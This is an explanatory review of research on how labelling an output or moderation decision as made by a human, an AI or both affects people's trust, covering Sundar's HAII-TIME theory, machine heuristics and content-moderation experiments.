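# How crediting an output to a human, an AI or both changes trust in it

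## What it means to credit an output to a person, a machine or both

Agency attribution is a person's belief about whether a human, a machine or both produced an output or made a decision. Researchers in communication and human–computer interaction study it because people often judge the same text, advice or decision differently when it is credited to a different source. Experiments on the question go back at least to 2000. The question has gained practical importance since AI systems began to write news stories and enforce the rules of online platforms.

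When a social network takes down a post, it can credit the removal, in its notice to the author, to a moderator, an AI system, or both working together. The author may accept the removal under one of these credits and resent it under another, even though the post is gone in every case and may have broken the same rule.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a version of this notice. Under the text issued by the Council of the European Union, hosting services must send affected users a statement of reasons. Where applicable, the statement must include information on the automated means used to make the decision and on whether automated means found the content. Online platforms also file their statements in a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists three values for the decision (fully, partially or not automated) and a separate yes-or-no field for automated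 detection. In one recent six-month period, platforms filed about 3.8 billion statements, and 43% of the decisions were fully automated, according to the front page of the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. Marketplaces and app stores also file there, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, so the percentage does not describe social networks alone.

The separate field for detection matters because it can show a machine's part in a removal credited to a person. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden, flags a post, and a moderator then reads it and removes it. The platform could truthfully tell the user that a moderator removed the post, though no moderator would have seen it without the classifier.

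### Source, label, belief and evaluation

Four things in this example are easy to confuse. The actual source is whoever or whatever made the decision. The source label is the wording or sign that identifies a source to the author, and it can be false. The author's belief about the source may not match the label. The author's evaluation is their judgment of the removal, for example that it was fair or a stupid mistake.

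Experimenters deliberately vary the label independently of the actual source. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people in the United States judge online comments on news stories. Each participant saw the comments under one of four labels (human, AI, human with AI assistance, AI with human assistance) or with no label. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so about three in five participants saw a false label.

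What readers believe about who produced an output can also differ from what the label says. Some overlook the label, and those who read it fill in what the wording leaves out. Participants in the same experiment took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean AI's ideas that a person had refined. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers expected headlines with that label to have been written entirely by AI, with no human supervision. Hybrid sources, which are presented as a human and an AI working together, are especially hard to interpret because readers have to guess who led.

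People form a view about who or what produced a piece of work even when it has no label. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) points out that users who do not know what kind of moderator handles their complaints may speculate about it. Much more evidence comes from art. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people sorted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, into human-made and machine-made. The median respondent got 60% right. Respondents also named a favourite, and 76.6% of them judged it to be human-made, compared with 54.6% when other respondents judged the same pictures.

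Believing that a person made a picture may make people like it more, but it is just as possible that people who are moved by a picture infer that a person must have made it. Chen and colleagues give both explanations and say that their data cannot fully separate them. Respondents chose their favourite only after sorting all the pictures, so they may also have picked from among those they had already decided were human. When researchers only observe belief and evaluation together, they cannot tell which one produced the other.

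### Layers of source

"The AI did it" is an incomplete description even when it is true. When a post is removed, a model may have scored it, and a company may have trained that model. An operator (here the platform or community) also wrote the rule and chose how high a score triggers removal, and sometimes a moderator used the tool and pressed the button. An author who blames "the AI" for the removal could mean any of these.

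In an early form of this question, Sundar and Nass (2000) asked in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* whether people who treat a computer socially are responding to the machine, or to an unseen programmer or some imagined person in another room. In their first study, all participants had an identical interaction with computers, but some were told they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. The two groups responded differently, which would not be expected if people ordinarily have the programmer in mind when they use a computer. A second study replaced the programmer with a "networker", another hypothetical human, and again found differences. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source.

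The inference is reasonable but somewhat indirect. The experiments show that people distinguish between a computer and its programmer. They don't establish whom people blame when a machine harms them, and having a post removed is closer to that situation than to a friendly session at a terminal. Participants in 2000 also knew they were interacting with a computer, while someone using a customer-service chat today may not know this.

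In news, one party may write a story and another select it for the reader. *Conceptualizing sources in online news* (2001) reports an experiment in which 48 people read the same six stories and were told, depending on their group, that news editors, the computer terminal, other readers or they themselves had selected them. Perceptions of the stories varied significantly with the credited selector, but groups of about a dozen people are too small to give a reliable estimate of how much. In *Source cues in online news*, Kang, Bae and colleagues (2011) varied the credibility of the source delivering the story separately from that of sources further back. They tested 231 people and found that the effects depended on how involved the reader was. A label that names only one of these sources may therefore affect a person whose own post has disappeared differently from a bystander.

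### What a label experiment can and cannot establish

The standard solution to the which-came-first problem is to assign labels at random. Researchers prepare one set of content and several labels, then randomly choose which label each participant sees. The groups should therefore be alike on average in age, politics, feelings about AI and everything else, and they all see the same content. If their average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the label caused the difference.

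That holds only if participants noticed the label, so researchers usually ask them, often at the end, what they were told. This question is called a manipulation check. Researchers then usually repeat the analysis without the people who failed it. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 415 of the 505 participants identified their label correctly. When the others were excluded, the results for trust held, but the advantage of "human with AI assistance" over "AI with human assistance" in overall evaluation became only suggestive. Such a re-analysis is useful, but random assignment made only the full groups comparable, and people who remember one label may differ from those who remember another. Participants who remember a label also may not believe it.

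A claim that the content was identical also needs checking, especially when the content is a conversation. In a 520-person experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), participants discussed a decision they were unsure about with a partner labelled as either an AI or a fellow participant. The partner was always a large language model, but in the "human" condition it was instructed to play a human participant, so the conversations could have differed in more than the label.

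Even a well-controlled label experiment measures only the effect of being told that AI was involved, not the effect of the involvement itself. If such an experiment shows that users dislike AI moderators, a platform still doesn't know whether they would dislike the AI's decisions. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) makes this distinction explicit and studies the neglected effect of AI involvement itself, using unlabeled posts that AI had altered. Undisclosed AI involvement had no significant effect, though prompts that led the AI to add new material could make a post seem more credible even though no one had verified anything.

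The effect of crediting a text to AI can also depend on what readers believe about the other texts they see with it. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical, human-written Airbnb profiles. Crediting a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. An AI label may therefore not have a single effect on trust, even for one kind of text.

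A stronger design varies the label and the actual source separately. Mitrevska and colleagues did this with portraits, showing thirty people AI-generated and real faces, each with no label, with "Made with AI" or with "Made by a human", while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Because some labels were true and others false, the researchers could test for effects of the face, the label and a conflict between the two. The brain responses they measured did not differ between AI-generated and real faces, but they did vary with the label. Any label produced a stronger early response, and false labels produced a stronger later one, which the researchers associate with re-evaluating the face. Viewers' gaze, however, rested more briefly on AI-generated faces whatever the label.

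Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that the faces gave viewers no reliable cue to their origin. That is hard to reconcile with how they chose the AI-generated faces, since they selected ones that an earlier group of 169 people had consistently recognised as artificial. The study had thirty viewers, so it is better evidence for the value of the design than for any general rule about labels. Other researchers have applied the same crossed design to medical advice.

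### Trust, credibility, legitimacy and compliance

The studies also measure different outcomes. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable" to a party one cannot monitor. Trust can be behavioural, as when someone relies on a partner under uncertainty, or subjective, as when someone rates the partner trustworthy on a questionnaire. Most label experiments measure subjective trust. Credibility is narrower than trust. It is how believable a source or message seems, and a reader can find a headline credible without risking anything on it. Scholars generally divide credibility into trustworthiness (the source means well and tells the truth) and expertise (the source knows the subject).

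Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people accept that a decision-maker has the right to decide, and researchers measure it by asking them. Normative legitimacy is whether the decision-maker actually has that right. Surveys cannot settle this, because people may accept an arbitrary authority or reject a fair one.

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), a study of post removals on Reddit, counts users as compliant to the degree that they neither cut back sharply on posting afterwards nor keep having posts removed. The paper connects this to Tyler's theory of procedural justice, which holds that people comply more readily with rules they regard as legitimate and fairly enforced. But the measure covers only conduct. A user who thinks a bot should not judge anyone still counts as compliant if they learn to format posts so that the bot doesn't remove them.

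These outcomes can change separately, so a finding about trust does not establish one about legitimacy or compliance. The 2025 review by Zhou and colleagues pooled 146 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones performing equally well. People rated the artificial partners as less competent and assigned them less responsibility for outcomes, but trust did not differ significantly. The evidence for equal trust was strong for behaviour and ambiguous for questionnaire ratings, which also varied a good deal between studies. The full title of *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) indicates a similar split for labels on online content, since it also reports "limited broader effects". In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, however, people who put more trust in the commenter nearly always gave a better overall evaluation too (a correlation of 0.89, where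 1 would be perfect agreement), perhaps because both sets of questions asked for a general impression of the same commenter.

### How large an effect is, and how it comes about

A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would seldom produce, but it may still be trivial. Effect size measures how large the difference is, and researchers express it in several ways. The simplest is the gap on the original scale. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, commenters labelled human got an average overall evaluation of 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for those labelled AI. Another is the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with the label, here about 12%. The remaining 88% reflects differences among people within the same group, which the label doesn't explain.

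Even a small difference can be statistically significant in a very large sample. In Zhou and colleagues' Reddit data, which cover nearly 11.8 million removals, how often users went on breaking rules differed significantly by kind of moderator. But the typical value was zero for every kind, and the researchers attributed the significance mostly to the number of cases.

Mediation concerns the steps between cause and effect. Altay and Gilardi, for example, claim that the label "AI-generated" leads readers to assume full automation, which lowers their estimate of a headline's accuracy. Another possible middle step is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut about what machines are like. To test for mediation, researchers commonly measure the middle step with a questionnaire and estimate how much of the label's effect passes through it. Random assignment supports a causal conclusion only about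 the first link, from label to belief. The link from belief to judgement is usually a correlation, open to the same doubt as the favourite pictures, unless the experimenters also vary the belief.

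## The theory: how a source label is meant to change judgement

The best-known account of how a source label affects people's judgement of an output is HAII-TIME, which S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State University, set out in 2020. He built it from older theories, some from when the machines being studied were desktop computers.

### From polite computer users to machine agency

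In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University began testing whether people apply the rules of social life to computers. Nass (1992) reported in *Computers Are Social Actors* that even people who knew computers well did so. For example, they judged a computer's performance by the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. In a well-known experiment from the same programme, people who rated a computer's performance on that same computer gave kinder ratings than people who used a different one, and they firmly denied having been polite to a machine. A 1994 paper with the same title as Nass's talk gave this line of research its name, usually shortened to CASA.

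CASA explains how people can see a computer as a source at all. But its main finding is that people treat computers much as they treat each other, so it gives little reason to expect their judgement to change when a label changes from "human" to "machine".

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) offers an explanation based on affordances, the actions that a technology makes possible. It groups them into modality (text, sound, video), agency (who or what appears as the source), interactivity and navigability. An affordance puts cues on the screen. A cue triggers a heuristic, or mental shortcut, which leads the user to judge quality and then credibility. In Sundar's example, a shopping site invites visitors to chat live with a service agent. The invitation is a cue that brings good service to mind, and visitors conclude, without checking, that the site's information is good too. *Designing for Responsible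 Trust in AI Systems* (2022) counts 29 shortcuts in Sundar's list.

The machine heuristic is one of the mental shortcuts that Sundar linked to agency. It is the assumption that if a machine chose a story, the choice must have been objective and free of ideology. In the 2001 news experiment, readers rated stories as better when they thought the computer terminal had selected them than when they thought news editors had. Sundar wrote that this was "probably" the machine heuristic at work, which at that stage was an explanation after the fact. Readers most favoured stories they thought other readers had selected, which he attributed to a different shortcut, that if others think a story is good, I should too.

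MAIN deals with what people infer from the look of an interface. *Toward a theory of interactive media effects (TIME)* (2015) combined it with three models of what happens when people use an interface: the interactivity effects model, the agency model of customization and the motivational technology model. The agency model holds that giving users a sense of control strongly affects their attitudes. In the combined theory, MAIN describes the cue route and the other three models describe the action route.

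In *Rise of Machine Agency*, Sundar (2020) then applied both routes to AI and added the machine's own agency to the theory. A customisable news portal in 2008 let its users act as their own editors, whereas a recommendation algorithm chooses for them. Sundar argues that reconciling machine agency with human agency will be important as algorithms determine more of what people see.

### The cue route and the action route

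A source label can change trust through the cue route, by calling up a person's stereotypes about the source. For example, a customer may open an airline's chat window and read "You are chatting with an automated assistant". The label may lead them to think of machines as accurate and precise, or as cold and unyielding, which are examples Sundar gave in Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence*, a news item about his 2020 article. The customer then applies the stereotype to the assistant, and so trusts its answer about baggage fees more, or less, than the same answer from a person.

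Sundar's 2008 chapter draws on earlier research to give three conditions for a source label to trigger a mental shortcut. People have to notice the label. The shortcut has to come readily to mind, as it does for people who use it often. It also has to fit the task, and a belief that machines are good at arithmetic is little help in judging an apology. If any condition fails, the label should make no difference. Sundar also points out that people who use a shortcut don't always skip the content. They can apply the shortcut deliberately, or read the whole message carefully but interpret it in light of the shortcut.

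In the action route, what people do with a system changes how they judge it. For *AI agency vs. human agency*, Kang and Lou interviewed 25 users of TikTok, a video app whose algorithm fills each person's feed based on what they watch, like and share. Many of them deliberately tried to train the algorithm. In HAII-TIME's terms, someone who likes certain videos to train it and then sees the feed change gains a sense of control over the algorithm and so judges it more favourably, without any label being involved. Kang and Lou connect the satisfaction this brings with a basic human motive to control one's surroundings.

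The user's own effort is essential here. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) distinguishes personalization, in which the system adapts automatically, from customization, in which users change the settings themselves and gain a stronger sense of control. But effort is also a burden. Sundar warned in the Penn State item that a smart speaker that keeps asking questions defeats its purpose, which is convenience.

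Interviews can show that people steer their feeds, but testing whether steering raises trust requires an experiment in which some users can give the system feedback and others can't. Molina and Sundar (2022) ran such an experiment in *When AI moderates online content* and found that steering did raise trust. Most label experiments leave out the action route. Someone who reads one labelled comment and fills in a questionnaire can't steer anything. This limits what such experiments can show about long-term users of a platform because, on Kang and Lou's reading of HAII-TIME, the action route is the one that can produce lasting effects.

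### Testing the machine heuristic

Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the shortcut more directly in 2019, in an experiment described in Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to find and buy a plane ticket with the help of either a human or a machine chat agent. After returning the flight information, the agent asked for credit card details, and participants reported whether they intended to give them. They also responded to five statements that measured how far they believed machines are more secure and trustworthy than people.

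Participants were more willing to give their details to the machine. Those with a stronger belief in the heuristic were more willing than the others when the agent was a machine, but no more willing when it was human. A simple equation shows why this pattern is informative:

willingness = k + (m × M) + (h × H) + (i × M × H)

Here M is 1 for a machine agent and 0 for a human one, H is the strength of a person's belief in the heuristic, and k, m, h and i are numbers the researchers estimate from the data. With a human agent, the last term is zero, so each extra point of belief changes willingness by h. With a machine agent, each point changes it by h + i. Sundar and Kim's result amounts to an h near zero and a positive i. If strong believers were just careless with their card details, h would be positive too, because they would also have been more willing to share them with the human agent.

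Sundar and Kim did not assign the belief at random, however, so something associated with it, such as familiarity with automated booking, could explain the result. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, although the Penn State item opens with the claim that people who trusted machines were more likely to "hand over their credit card numbers", as if they had done so.

People can also draw the opposite conclusion about machines and privacy. In two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 participants, Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli found that consumers trusted a brand less when they disclosed information to an AI than to a human. The consumers inferred that an AI shares information with a larger audience, and felt exploited. Sundar, discussing the travellers, suggested that people believe machines don't gossip. Both may be right, because being willing to disclose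 information is different from trusting the company. But people evidently don't always associate the word "machine" with the same belief, even about privacy alone.

This makes it important to measure the belief well. In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a questionnaire to do so through three studies. They drew candidate statements from a formal definition of the concept and an open-ended survey of 270 people. A second survey of 448 people showed which statements grouped together, and a third of 411 people tested whether the same grouping held in new data. The result was a seven-item scale, along with six sets of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

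Yang and Sundar treat the seven items as reflections of a single underlying belief, so a person who agrees with one should tend to agree with the rest. They treat the descriptive words as formative, meaning that the words together make up the belief but a person need not agree with all of them. For example, someone can think machines are efficient without thinking they are fair.

Yang and Sundar define the machine heuristic as an assumption that machines perform better than people. Someone who scores low on their scale doesn't make this assumption, but doesn't necessarily believe that machines perform badly. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, treat the unfavourable belief as a separate heuristic. Their positive machine heuristic is the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and their negative machine heuristic is the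 belief that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements. They found that trust in other people, fear of AI, heavy and skilled use of technology, and political ideology all helped to predict which heuristic a user would apply to content moderation. For example, people who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines.

### How two shortcuts can cancel out

The two beliefs are compatible, and an AI label can trigger both in the same person. Its effect on trust then has several parts:

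total effect = direct effect + (a1 × b1) + (a2 × b2)

The total effect is the difference in average trust between people who see an AI label and people who see a human label on the same output. On the positive path, a1 is how much the AI label strengthens the positive machine heuristic, and b1 is how much trust changes for each one-point increase in that heuristic. Their product is the change in trust that comes through this belief. On the negative path, a2 and b2 are the same measures for the negative machine heuristic, and b2 is below zero because this belief reduces trust. The direct effect is the change in trust that the label causes in any other way, such as by reminding people that they dislike AI companies.

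Some invented numbers show how these effects combine. Suppose an AI label strengthens the positive heuristic by 0.8 points, and each point adds 0.5 to trust, so this path raises trust by 0.40. Suppose the label also strengthens the negative heuristic by 0.5 points, and each point takes 0.8 off trust, so this path lowers trust by 0.40. If there is no direct effect, the total is zero, and a researcher who measured only trust would report that the label did nothing. If the task were judging whether a joke is cruel rather than spotting banned words, the label might strengthen the negative heuristic more, say by 0.8 points. The negative path would then lower trust by 0.64, and the label's total effect would be to lower trust by 0.24 points.

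The average effect can also be zero if half the readers gain trust and the other half lose just as much. Ratings will then usually be more spread out under the AI label than under the human one, which researchers can check. Differences between readers can also make the formula inaccurate. If the label strengthens the positive heuristic most in the readers who give that heuristic the most weight, the average effect through that path is larger than the average a1 multiplied by the average b1.

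Sometimes a label has no effect. The review by Zhou, Corbett and colleagues found no significant overall difference in trust, which could mean either that people were indifferent to the label or that two opposing beliefs cancelled out. To find out which, researchers have to measure beliefs as well as trust. Molina and Sundar did so in their moderation experiment, where users trusted AI as much as humans overall, but their trust depended on which heuristic the label triggered.

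Mental shortcuts are hard to measure. According to Sundar's 2008 chapter, people are usually unaware of using one and can say only that a message seems credible. If a questionnaire then asks them whether machines are accurate, they may answer in a way that justifies the rating they just gave. Sundar and Kim partly avoided this problem by measuring a general belief about machines, so participants didn't have to report what they were thinking when the agent asked for a card number.

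### Hybrid sources

Researchers have also applied the theory to hybrid sources, though readers can easily overestimate what Sundar claimed about them in the 2020 article. Its abstract discusses the tension between human and machine agency but does not mention labels that credit a person and an AI together. When Sundar told Penn State that the action route is "really about collaboration", he meant collaboration between an AI and its user. Kang and Lou attribute a fuller scheme to the article, in which users may let the machine guide them, take control themselves, or work with it so that each makes the other more capable. They call this last outcome synergy.

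In Kang and Lou's idea of synergy, the human is again the user. When a removal notice credits "our AI and a moderator", the human is a stranger, and the person whose post was removed controls neither the moderator nor the AI. Synergy in this sense therefore doesn't predict how that person will react to the notice.

The label's wording is a cue, so any prediction has to come from the cue route, which allows several outcomes. The mention of AI might trigger the positive heuristic while the mention of a person keeps the negative one from coming to mind. With the first set of invented numbers, this would leave a gain of 0.40. The label might instead weaken both heuristics equally and produce no gain. Or readers might expect bias from the person and rigidity from the machine. Sundar's own work doesn't settle which of these happens. In 2019 he told Penn State that identifying a system as a machine,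 with no human in the loop, could increase trust. In 2022 he and Molina tested whether involving human moderators would help people rely on AI appropriately.

To choose between these possibilities, researchers need to measure what people believe when they see a hybrid label. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, measured the machine heuristic among 480 people for fact-checks credited to a human, an AI or both in collaboration. People's beliefs about who did the work may also depend on how it turned out. Jia, Wu and Sundar, in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, studied how people divide agency between themselves and a machine teammate. One of their starting points was the self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on something else. Similarly, a user whose post disappears could think the decision was bad and conclude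 that the AI was in charge.

### Rival accounts

Other researchers have explained reactions to machines without a theory of interfaces. In a 2015 paper, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. They found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes in its forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster.

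Aversion in this sense is a reaction to seeing errors, so it gives no clear prediction about a label on an unfamiliar system. Sundar uses the term more broadly, for mistrust that comes from bad experiences with other algorithms, such as a deepfake or a poor product recommendation. He contrasts it with automation bias, which is too much trust in machines, as when pilots rely so heavily on autopilot that they are unprepared for a malfunction. Kang and Lou cite later work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were less averse to an algorithm if they could adjust it, as the action route would predict.

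Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite preference in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people making numerical estimates gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. These people had not first watched the algorithm fail, so the finding doesn't contradict Dietvorst's.

In 2018, Min Kyung Lee proposed that the effect of a source label depends on the kind of task. Lee asked people about decisions made by a manager or by an algorithm. People judged the two equally fair and trustworthy for tasks she classed as mechanical, such as assigning work and scheduling shifts. For those she classed as human, such as hiring staff and evaluating their work, they judged the algorithm less fair and trustworthy, saying that it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements.

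Their reasons are very close to the negative machine heuristic. Lee's results differ from Sundar's theory mainly on mechanical tasks, where she found no difference between human and machine, although a strong positive heuristic should favour the machine. Sundar and Kim's travellers did favour the machine for a routine card payment. This supports the heuristic, but handling a card number also raises privacy questions that scheduling a shift does not.

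### Can any result count against the theory?

A theory that allows an AI label to raise trust, lower it or leave it unchanged seems able to explain any result. If trust rises, a researcher can say that the positive heuristic was stronger. If trust falls, the negative one was, and if nothing changes, the two cancelled out. Given after the experiment, these explanations only restate the result. MAIN is especially open to this complaint because it has 29 heuristics and Sundar says that whether the agency heuristics help or harm credibility is likely to depend on the content.

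But this objection applies much more to the label's total effect on trust than to the steps that lead to it. HAII-TIME requires that an AI label bring some belief about machines to mind, that this belief predict trust, and that people who hold it more strongly react more strongly to the label. Any of these can turn out to be false. If the strongest believers in Sundar and Kim's experiment had been no more willing than the sceptics to give a machine their card details, the result would have counted against the machine heuristic, regardless of the average response.

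Researchers can also state beforehand which task should favour which source. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considered two opposing predictions. People might trust an AI fact-checker more because it is accurate at spotting the tell-tale features of fake news, or less because it lacks the subjectivity needed to corroborate evidence. The preregistered experiment varied both the source and the method of fact-checking (by evidence, by features or unexplained). If the two shortcuts work as described, trust in the AI relative to the human should be higher when the fact-checker examines features than when it examines evidence. The same gap in trust under both methods would count against the theory, whichever source people trusted more.

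This defence works only if researchers can classify the task before seeing the result, which is difficult for content moderation. A platform may use "enforcing its rules" to describe both mechanical tasks, such as matching a post against a list of banned links, and tasks that need judgement, such as deciding whether a remark about a friend's death is a threat, a joke or a cry for help. Based on their Reddit data, Zhou, Young and colleagues have proposed adding the severity of the violation to the theory. This may well improve its predictions, but it also gives researchers another way to explain results that don't fit, so it needs testing on different data.

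The beliefs may also be changing. Sundar describes heuristics as generalisations that people refine with experience, and the machines people use now are different from those he wrote about in 2008. *"Good" and "Bad" Machine Agency in the Context of Human-AI Communication* (Brandtzaeg, You and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending his theory to ChatGPT. Someone who has seen a chatbot invent a reference may no longer associate machines with accuracy, and someone who has confided in one may no longer think of them as cold. The same label could then have a different effect in 2026 from the one it had in 2019. HAII-TIME can accommodate that, but researchers who attribute the difference to changed beliefs have to show that the beliefs changed.

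## Flagging harmful posts: AI, human and joint moderators compared

In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar tested both routes of HAII-TIME, cues and actions. Every participant saw a label naming the moderator (the cue), and some could also suggest changes to the system (the action). The posts involved possible hate speech or suicidal ideation (thoughts of killing oneself). Both are hard to identify from words alone, since people quote slurs to condemn them and say they want to die when they are only exaggerating. If people ever distrust AI moderators for missing context, they should do so here.

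### What participants saw

Molina and Sundar recruited 676 people in the United States and told them they were helping to test a moderation system still in development, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*. Participants read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then one of four social media posts. They also saw whether the post had been flagged, and whether an AI, a human or both had made the decision. Unitary, a company that sells moderation services, says in its research summary *Human vs. Machine* that the AI and the human each had an avatar, and that both avatars appeared together for a joint decision.

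The study also varied how much participants learned about the method. In a third of the conditions, they saw only the decision and its source. In another third, they also saw a list of keywords that counted as signs of a violation. In the rest, they saw the list and could suggest more words for it. Molina and Sundar call this last design interactive transparency because it shows users how a system decides and lets them give it feedback.

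One participant might therefore read a post that hinted at suicide, learn that an AI had flagged it, look through the AI's keywords and propose another. Another might read the same post, learn that an AI and a human had together decided not to flag it, and see no keywords. The three sources, three levels of transparency and two decisions made 18 combinations. Each participant saw only one, so about 38 people saw each. Participants then answered questions about their trust in the system, how well they understood it, whether they agreed with the decision and what they thought of machines in general.

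Both the decision participants saw ("flagged" or "not flagged") and the label were assigned at random, so the AI couldn't earn more trust by making better decisions than the human. As Unitary points out, participants were also bystanders, so their answers don't capture how people feel when their own posts are moderated.

### Why average trust came out equal

On average, participants trusted the AI as much as the human. With about 225 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread). A strong general preference for either source is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a mild one.

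Although average trust was equal, people reacted to the AI label in opposite ways. Trust was higher when the AI triggered the belief that machines are accurate and objective (the positive machine heuristic) and lower when it triggered the belief that they miss the nuances of language (the negative machine heuristic), according to Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content*.

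Equal trust is still surprising if Min Kyung Lee is right that people distrust algorithms with tasks that call for human judgement, because recognising a suicidal post surely calls for it. The keyword list included in two-thirds of the conditions may be part of the reason, since it makes moderation look like matching words, which people readily believe machines can do. Participants may also have had a low opinion of human moderators. People who distrusted others put more trust in the AI's classifications, which Sundar attributed to a belief that machines are accurate, objective and free from ideological bias.

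Penn State also reports that "power users", who are experienced with information technology, trusted AI moderators less because they believed machines miss nuances of language. Conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation, which the researchers thought might come from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. The equal averages therefore depend partly on who took part, and a different mix of people could have favored either AI or human moderators. Molina and Sundar recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose workers earn money at a computer and may well include a larger share of power users than the general public.

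These findings about individuals are correlations, and participants answered the questions about themselves after the demonstration. Seeing one moderation decision could have changed how much they said they trust AI, one of the traits measured, though it is unlikely to have changed their politics.

The two researchers drew somewhat different lessons from the same data. Molina suggested emphasising human involvement to people with negative stereotypes of AI, and the accuracy of AI to people with positive ones. Sundar said that people with too much faith in AI should hear about its limitations. If someone already trusts AI moderation too much, Molina's suggestion would raise that trust further, while Sundar's would lower it. Both researchers say they want trust to match what the technology can do, and by that standard Sundar's advice is better. A platform that wants fewer complaints, however,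 has a reason to prefer Molina's.

### What feedback added

Letting participants suggest keywords raised their trust. Molina and Sundar attribute the gain to a greater sense of agency, which is an example of the action route. According to Penn State, people who added their own terms to the AI's list trusted the AI as much as a human editor.

Molina and Sundar assigned the opportunity to give feedback at random, so it is fair to say that it caused the increase in trust. It is less certain that trust rose because participants felt more in control. Those who felt more in control may have trusted the system more for some other reason, such as liking the task. Participants may also have taken the invitation to give feedback as a sign that the developer meant well. In that case, the invitation was a cue about the people behind the system, and some of the increase in trust could have come through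 the cue route.

The feedback could not have made the displayed decision more accurate, because that decision had already been set at random. Participants trusted the system more without any evidence that it had improved. This is a problem for the experiment's stated aim of promoting *appropriate* reliance on AI. A suggestion box that makes users trust a poor moderation system more leaves them worse off.

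It is also unclear how to offer the same control over a modern system. Anyone can read and extend a keyword filter's list, but a language model that classifies a post by its overall meaning has no such list. A platform would have to let users do something else, such as correct a decision or comment on a written rule. On a large platform, thousands of people would make suggestions, some of them to silence opponents or protect their own abuse, and the platform would have to ignore many of the suggestions. Participants in a single session could not find out whether their word made any difference, but long-term users would, and they could eventually lose trust if their suggestions never changed anything.

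### Clear and ambiguous cases

Average trust can also hide differences between posts. Marie Ozanne and colleagues examined this in 2022 in an experiment on harassment, which Unitary also summarised. They placed 397 people on a simulated social network for two days. The network ran on Truman, a platform developed at Cornell University. According to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, people used the site to post pictures of food and comment on other posts, while preprogrammed bots played the other users. Participants created accounts, posted and logged in at least twice a day. Once a day they saw a comment with a notice that it had been flagged as harassment. The notice attributed the flag to an automated system or to other users, or gave no source.

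Participants trusted the automated system less than they trusted other users, but about as much as the unnamed source. They rated all three as similarly fair. They considered the automated system less accountable, meaning less likely to act in users' interests, but only when it was unclear whether the comment was harassment. Ozanne and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine's judgement in clear-cut cases, but in ambiguous ones start to doubt again whether it is accurate and whose values it reflects.

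The automated system may have been trusted less here, but equally in Molina and Sundar's study, because the human alternative was different. Ozanne and colleagues compared the machine with fellow users, and people may trust a judgement because it comes from their peers. Readers in the 2001 news experiment likewise favoured stories that they thought other readers had selected. The wording may also have contributed. One notice credited "our automated system", and "our" points to the company that runs the site, while "other users" does not, so some of the distrust could have been of the company.

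The result for ambiguous comments fits the negative heuristic well, because a machine's failure to grasp nuance matters only when a comment is nuanced. It also suggests that moderation labels would be better tested by varying how ambiguous the comments are. Molina and Sundar varied the type of harm, but hate speech can include both a blunt threat and a bitter joke, and people may be content to let a machine judge only the threat.

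### When joint moderation helped

Wang and Kim (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media*, found that joint moderation had a benefit only under narrow conditions. In their experiment with 478 participants, they varied whether an AI, a human or both had removed hate speech and whether the decision came with an explanation. The hate speech targeted either Muslims or gay people.

Overall, participants found the decisions equally trustworthy and were equally willing to accept them, whichever moderator had made them. When a decision came with an explanation, however, they considered a joint decision more trustworthy than the same decision by a human alone, and this made them more willing to accept it. The effect was significant only when the hate speech targeted Muslims.

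One possible reason is that an explanation gives people something to evaluate, and a machine's involvement then reassures them that the human did not act out of political bias. This could explain the effect for hate speech against Muslims, where people might suspect a moderator of taking sides. It does not explain why the effect was not significant for hate speech against gay people, where they might have the same suspicion.

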